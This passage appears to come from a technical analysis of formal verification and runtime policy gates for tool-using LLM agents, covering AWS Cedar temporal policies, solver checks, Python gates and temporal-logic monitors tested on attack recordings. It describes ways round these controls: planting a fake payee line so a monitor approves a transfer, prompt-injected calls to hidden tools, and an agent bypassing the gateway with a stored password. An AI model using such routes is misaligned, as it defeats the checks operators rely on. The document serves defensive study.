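According to InfoQ, Cedar's automated-reasoning tools don't support temporal conditions, and AWS says this is why it created a separate language instead of extending Cedar. Yet AWS's example command for creating a temporal policy uses the strict validation mode, `FAIL_ON_ANY_FINDINGS`, so a developer could mistake a pass for a proof about sequences of tool calls.

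The shop can still recover part of the proof by analyzing a plain Cedar copy of its policy. In the copy, it deletes every `forbid` that depends on history and removes the temporal conditions from every `permit`. Both changes can only add to the permit set. If P is the full policy, h is any history and C is the copy, then

sem(P, h) ⊆ sem(C)

where sem(P, h) is the set of requests that P permits after history h. If the solver proves that C permits nothing in B, the set of forbidden requests, then P never permits anything in B either, whatever happened earlier in the session. The shop's proof about single refunds therefore survives the new cap. Usefulness doesn't carry over, because the full policy may refuse requests that the copy permits.

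A short proof by hand can also establish the cap itself. Let S be the total of a clerk's authorized refunds over the last 24 hours of one session. The engine authorizes a refund of a dollars only if S + a < 4,500, so the new total is below 4,500. A refusal leaves S unchanged. When an old refund leaves the window, S falls if all amounts are positive. Since S starts at zero, it never reaches 4,500. The proof also requires the engine to record each authorized request before it decides the next one. It covers a whole sequence of requests, but someone has to write a separate proof for each rule.

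Guardrail conditions raise a different difficulty. A guardrail is a detector that examines text for problems such as prompt injection or private data. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announces that gateway rules can use a guardrail's results on both a call's inputs and the tool's outputs. A rule could block a refund whose note appears to contain a card number, which no Cedar rule can detect.

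AWS's *Policy authoring guide* explains that the guardrail computes its result when the engine evaluates the rule, so before deployment a solver has no formula that connects a note to its score. The solver can treat the score as an arbitrary number and prove what holds for every score, but it can't prove that the detector will recognize every card number. The plain Cedar copy works here too, with the guardrail conditions removed like the temporal ones.

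AWS also shows a rule that combines all three types of condition. Its guardrail checks a field called `body` on the transfer tool, but the tool's listed inputs are two accounts and an amount. A developer who copies the example should correct the field first, because the guardrail may not protect anything if the field it checks is missing.

### A solver that checks each planned call

A solver can also check calls one at a time during enforcement. Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, tested this on the airline part of τ²-bench, with 50 tasks, 13 tools and a 1,242-word policy document.

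When the agent plans a call, a language model extracts the relevant facts from the conversation and the call's arguments, such as when the customer made the booking. A program adds these facts to a formula of the policy, and Z3 looks for values of the remaining unknowns that satisfy the combined formula. If Z3 finds such values, the call runs. If none exist, the checker blocks the call and returns the conflicting conditions to the agent, which can revise its plan up to three times.

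In a proof before deployment, the solver searches for a violation, so a missing fact tends to produce a false alarm. Here, it searches for a way to make the call acceptable, so a missing fact or condition tends to let the call through. One draft of the policy formula contained roughly this rule:

booked within 24 hours → may cancel

The rule allows cancellations within 24 hours but doesn't prohibit later ones. For a booking made last week, the rule's condition is false, so the solver can set "may cancel" to true without contradicting anything. The formula must also state that cancellation requires one of the permitted reasons.

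Language models produced many faults of this kind. Formulas that a model wrote directly often had syntax errors. Repairing them with Z3's error messages gave valid formulas of 50 to 60 lines that omitted essential conditions. An AWS tool produced about 600 lines. Another language model estimated that these covered about 95% of the policy, but many of the rules were still too loose. The final version needed manual corrections.

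The checker reduced the share of invalid calls among the agent's calls that change records from about half to 29%, though the agent also made fewer of the correct changes. Overall task success improved slightly. Success also became more consistent. As the number of attempts rose from one to four, the rate of succeeding on every attempt fell by 26% with the checker, compared with 40% without it.

The results have two limits. Winston and colleagues found and repaired some loose rules by running the benchmark, so they tuned the formula on the same tasks they used to evaluate it. Z3 also can only reason about the facts it receives. If the extracting model records the wrong booking date, the solver's decision will be logically correct for that date but may be wrong for the actual booking.

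### Hand-written gates that read the database

*Reason Less, Verify More* avoids that problem by taking its facts from the airline's database. It tests four short Python functions, called gates, that each allow a proposed call or refuse it with a reason. One gate blocks cancellations that the policy doesn't allow, another blocks incorrect baggage changes, and a third blocks changes to the number of passengers. The fourth blocks changes to any record that the agent hasn't yet read in the session, so it is a simple rule about the sequence of calls.

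With GPT-4o mini as the agent, the gates raised success on the 50 airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%, or from 74 to 105 of 250 attempts. A second test with 750 attempts per condition showed almost the same improvement, from 30.8% to 43.1%. Most of the improvement came from tasks in which a gate refused at least one call.

The gates differed greatly in quality. A separate audit compared each refused call with the benchmark's correct solution:

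| Gate | Refusals | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 (100%) |
| Read before changing | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 (100%) |

The baggage gate nearly always blocked a change that the agent should have made. Even correct refusals don't guarantee better results. In a test that removed one gate at a time, only removing the cancellation gate lowered the success rate. Removing the passenger-count gate raised it by four points, although all nine of that gate's refusals were correct. After a refusal, an agent may find a permitted solution or get stuck. On one task, the same gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five attempts.

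Reading the database helped most when a customer lied. In one task, the customer gives a false account of the booking to get it cancelled. The agents with gates solved this task in all 16 attempts, while the agents without gates solved it at most once in 16.

If a gate crashes, the call runs anyway. This prevents a software fault from stopping legitimate work, but it creates the same weakness as a Cedar `forbid` that fails during evaluation. The gates are also ordinary Python, so Cedar's tools can't prove anything about them.

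The evidence comes from one airline benchmark, and the team that wrote the gates did so with its policy and tasks in view. In the retail part, where the tools themselves reject many forbidden calls, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that may be due to chance. With a stronger model, GPT-5.2, the airline success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody has replicated that result.

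### Temporal rules on recorded attacks

None of these tests shows how well rules over sequences detect attacks. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) examined this by replaying recorded conversations through MonPoly, an existing program that checks event logs against temporal rules. The rules use metric first-order temporal logic, which can refer to particular payees and to time limits. Dogwood's operators build on a subset of the same logic.

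Their five general rules require approval before any risky action of a given type, such as deleting data or sending money. In recordings of GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%). In STAC, a collection of attacks that combine apparently harmless calls to cause harm, they flagged 347 of 483 (71.8%). But they also flagged 36 of 123 ordinary conversations (29.3%), which is too many for rules that would block calls automatically.

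These figures are weak evidence of the value of looking at history, because the AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals. Each user sends a single message at the start and can't approve anything later. Every risky action therefore violates the rules, and a simple list of risky tools would have given the same results. In τ-bench, by contrast, Kekatos and colleagues found that 52.5% of 1,980 conversations contain a user's permission before a change. But τ-bench doesn't label attacks, so they couldn't measure detection.

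A more specific rule did make use of the history. It flags a transfer to payee p if p never appeared earlier as a party to a past transaction:

transfer(p) ∧ ¬◆known_payee(p)

The symbol ◆ means "at some earlier time". On AgentDojo's banking tasks, this rule flagged 6 of 25 ordinary conversations, while the general rule on money transfers flagged 11. This rule also detected fewer of the successful attacks, 70.0% compared with 79.2% for the general rule.

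An attacker can exploit this rule by writing to the history it relies on. Kekatos and colleagues added one line to each flagged conversation that presented the attacker's account as a normal transaction partner. The monitor then accepted the transfer in 94% of 403 cases. They fixed this by trusting a payee only if it came from the result of a lookup the agent had actually made. None of the planted lines worked after that, and detection on the original recordings didn't change. AWS's rule on transfers to looked-up accounts has a similar form. Neither rule protects against a lookup tool that returns false data.

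The recordings also lack real timestamps, so Kekatos and colleagues could test time limits only on logs they had written themselves. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, some rule fired before the final harmful call, which suggests that a live system could have intervened in time. But after a refusal the agent might have tried another approach, and a replay can't show whether it would have.

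### Actions that never reach the gateway

Every control at the gateway depends on the agent's consequential actions passing through it. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, which introduces temporal policies and a separate rate limit in the gateway, calls the gateway the natural place for such limits "because every call passes through it". This is true only if the deployment is set up that way.

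Suppose the shop's agent can also run commands on a computer that holds a password for the refund system. The agent can then request a refund directly, bypassing the `forbid` rules and the running total. The proof is still correct, because it only covers requests that the policy engine evaluates. To prevent this, the shop can give the password only to the gateway and configure the refund system to reject requests from anywhere else. The shop can also test this by trying to reach the refund system from the agent's environment.

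Isolation supports the assumption by limiting what else the agent can reach. AWS has since introduced Strands Box, a sandbox for agents that uses Dogwood, arguing that agents increasingly read files, run commands and execute generated code.

Temporal policies don't cover every call that passes through a gateway. AWS uses a token to connect an agent's calls across several components. If a company's own software sits between two of them and doesn't forward the token, temporal policies don't apply beyond that point. They also don't apply to requests between a gateway and an agent hosted in a different AWS account or region.

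Some consequential actions aren't tool calls. For example, the airline in τ²-bench bans unrequested offers of compensation. The agent would make such an offer in its reply to the customer, so a gateway that checks only tool calls can't stop it.

### Hiding tools that the policy would always deny

AgentCore also uses the policy to decide which tools to show an agent. When the agent requests the list of tools, the gateway evaluates the rules with the facts it already has, such as the user's role, and leaves the arguments unknown. If the rules would deny a call to a tool whatever the arguments are, the gateway omits that tool from the list. A clerk's agent would still see `process_refund`, because the policy permits some amounts, but it wouldn't see a tool for closing customer accounts if only managers could use it.

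Hiding the tool uses a statement about all inputs to limit what the agent does. It should also save the agent some failed attempts, and it keeps useless descriptions out of the model's input. The agent could still try to call a hidden tool, because an injected instruction could supply the tool's name or the model could guess it from the names of similar tools. AWS's claim that an agent can't attempt to call a tool it doesn't know exists therefore seems too strong. The gateway would still refuse the call, so the protection comes from enforcement rather than from hiding the tool.

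### How much a proof on single calls is worth

AWS describes its policies as a "safety envelope" within which an agent can operate freely. The best argument for this view is that a proof about one call makes other limits more useful. Suppose the shop has proved that a clerk can't refund more than $499 in one call, and a rate limit allows three refunds a day. Then the clerk can refund at most 3 × $499 = $1,497 a day. In general, if no call can exceed m dollars and the agent can make at most k calls, the total can't exceed k × m dollars.

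The rate limit alone guarantees much less. If someone had typed 5,000 instead of 500 in the policy, the same three calls could pay out 3 × 4,999 = $14,997. The proof would expose that mistake before an agent could exploit it.

The opposing view is that a proof about single calls can make people more confident than it justifies. AWS says that organizations need "mathematical certainty that their policies will behave as intended", but a solver can only compare a policy with the intentions somebody wrote down. People who rely on the result may not know how narrow it is. Kekatos and colleagues argue that harmful sequences are rarely visible in any single call. A manager who hears that a solver has verified the refund policy may reasonably assume that the policy prevents a loss of $4,990, and stop looking for a rule that would prevent it.

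Which view is more convincing depends on how the harm arises. A single call can delete a customer database, so a proof that no permitted call does so removes a serious risk. Refund fraud can accumulate over many small payments, and the proof limits only the size of each one. Wording also affects the risk of false confidence. The shop can prove that "No clerk can refund more than $499 in one call through this gateway", and this claim doesn't imply a limit on the total refunded over several calls.
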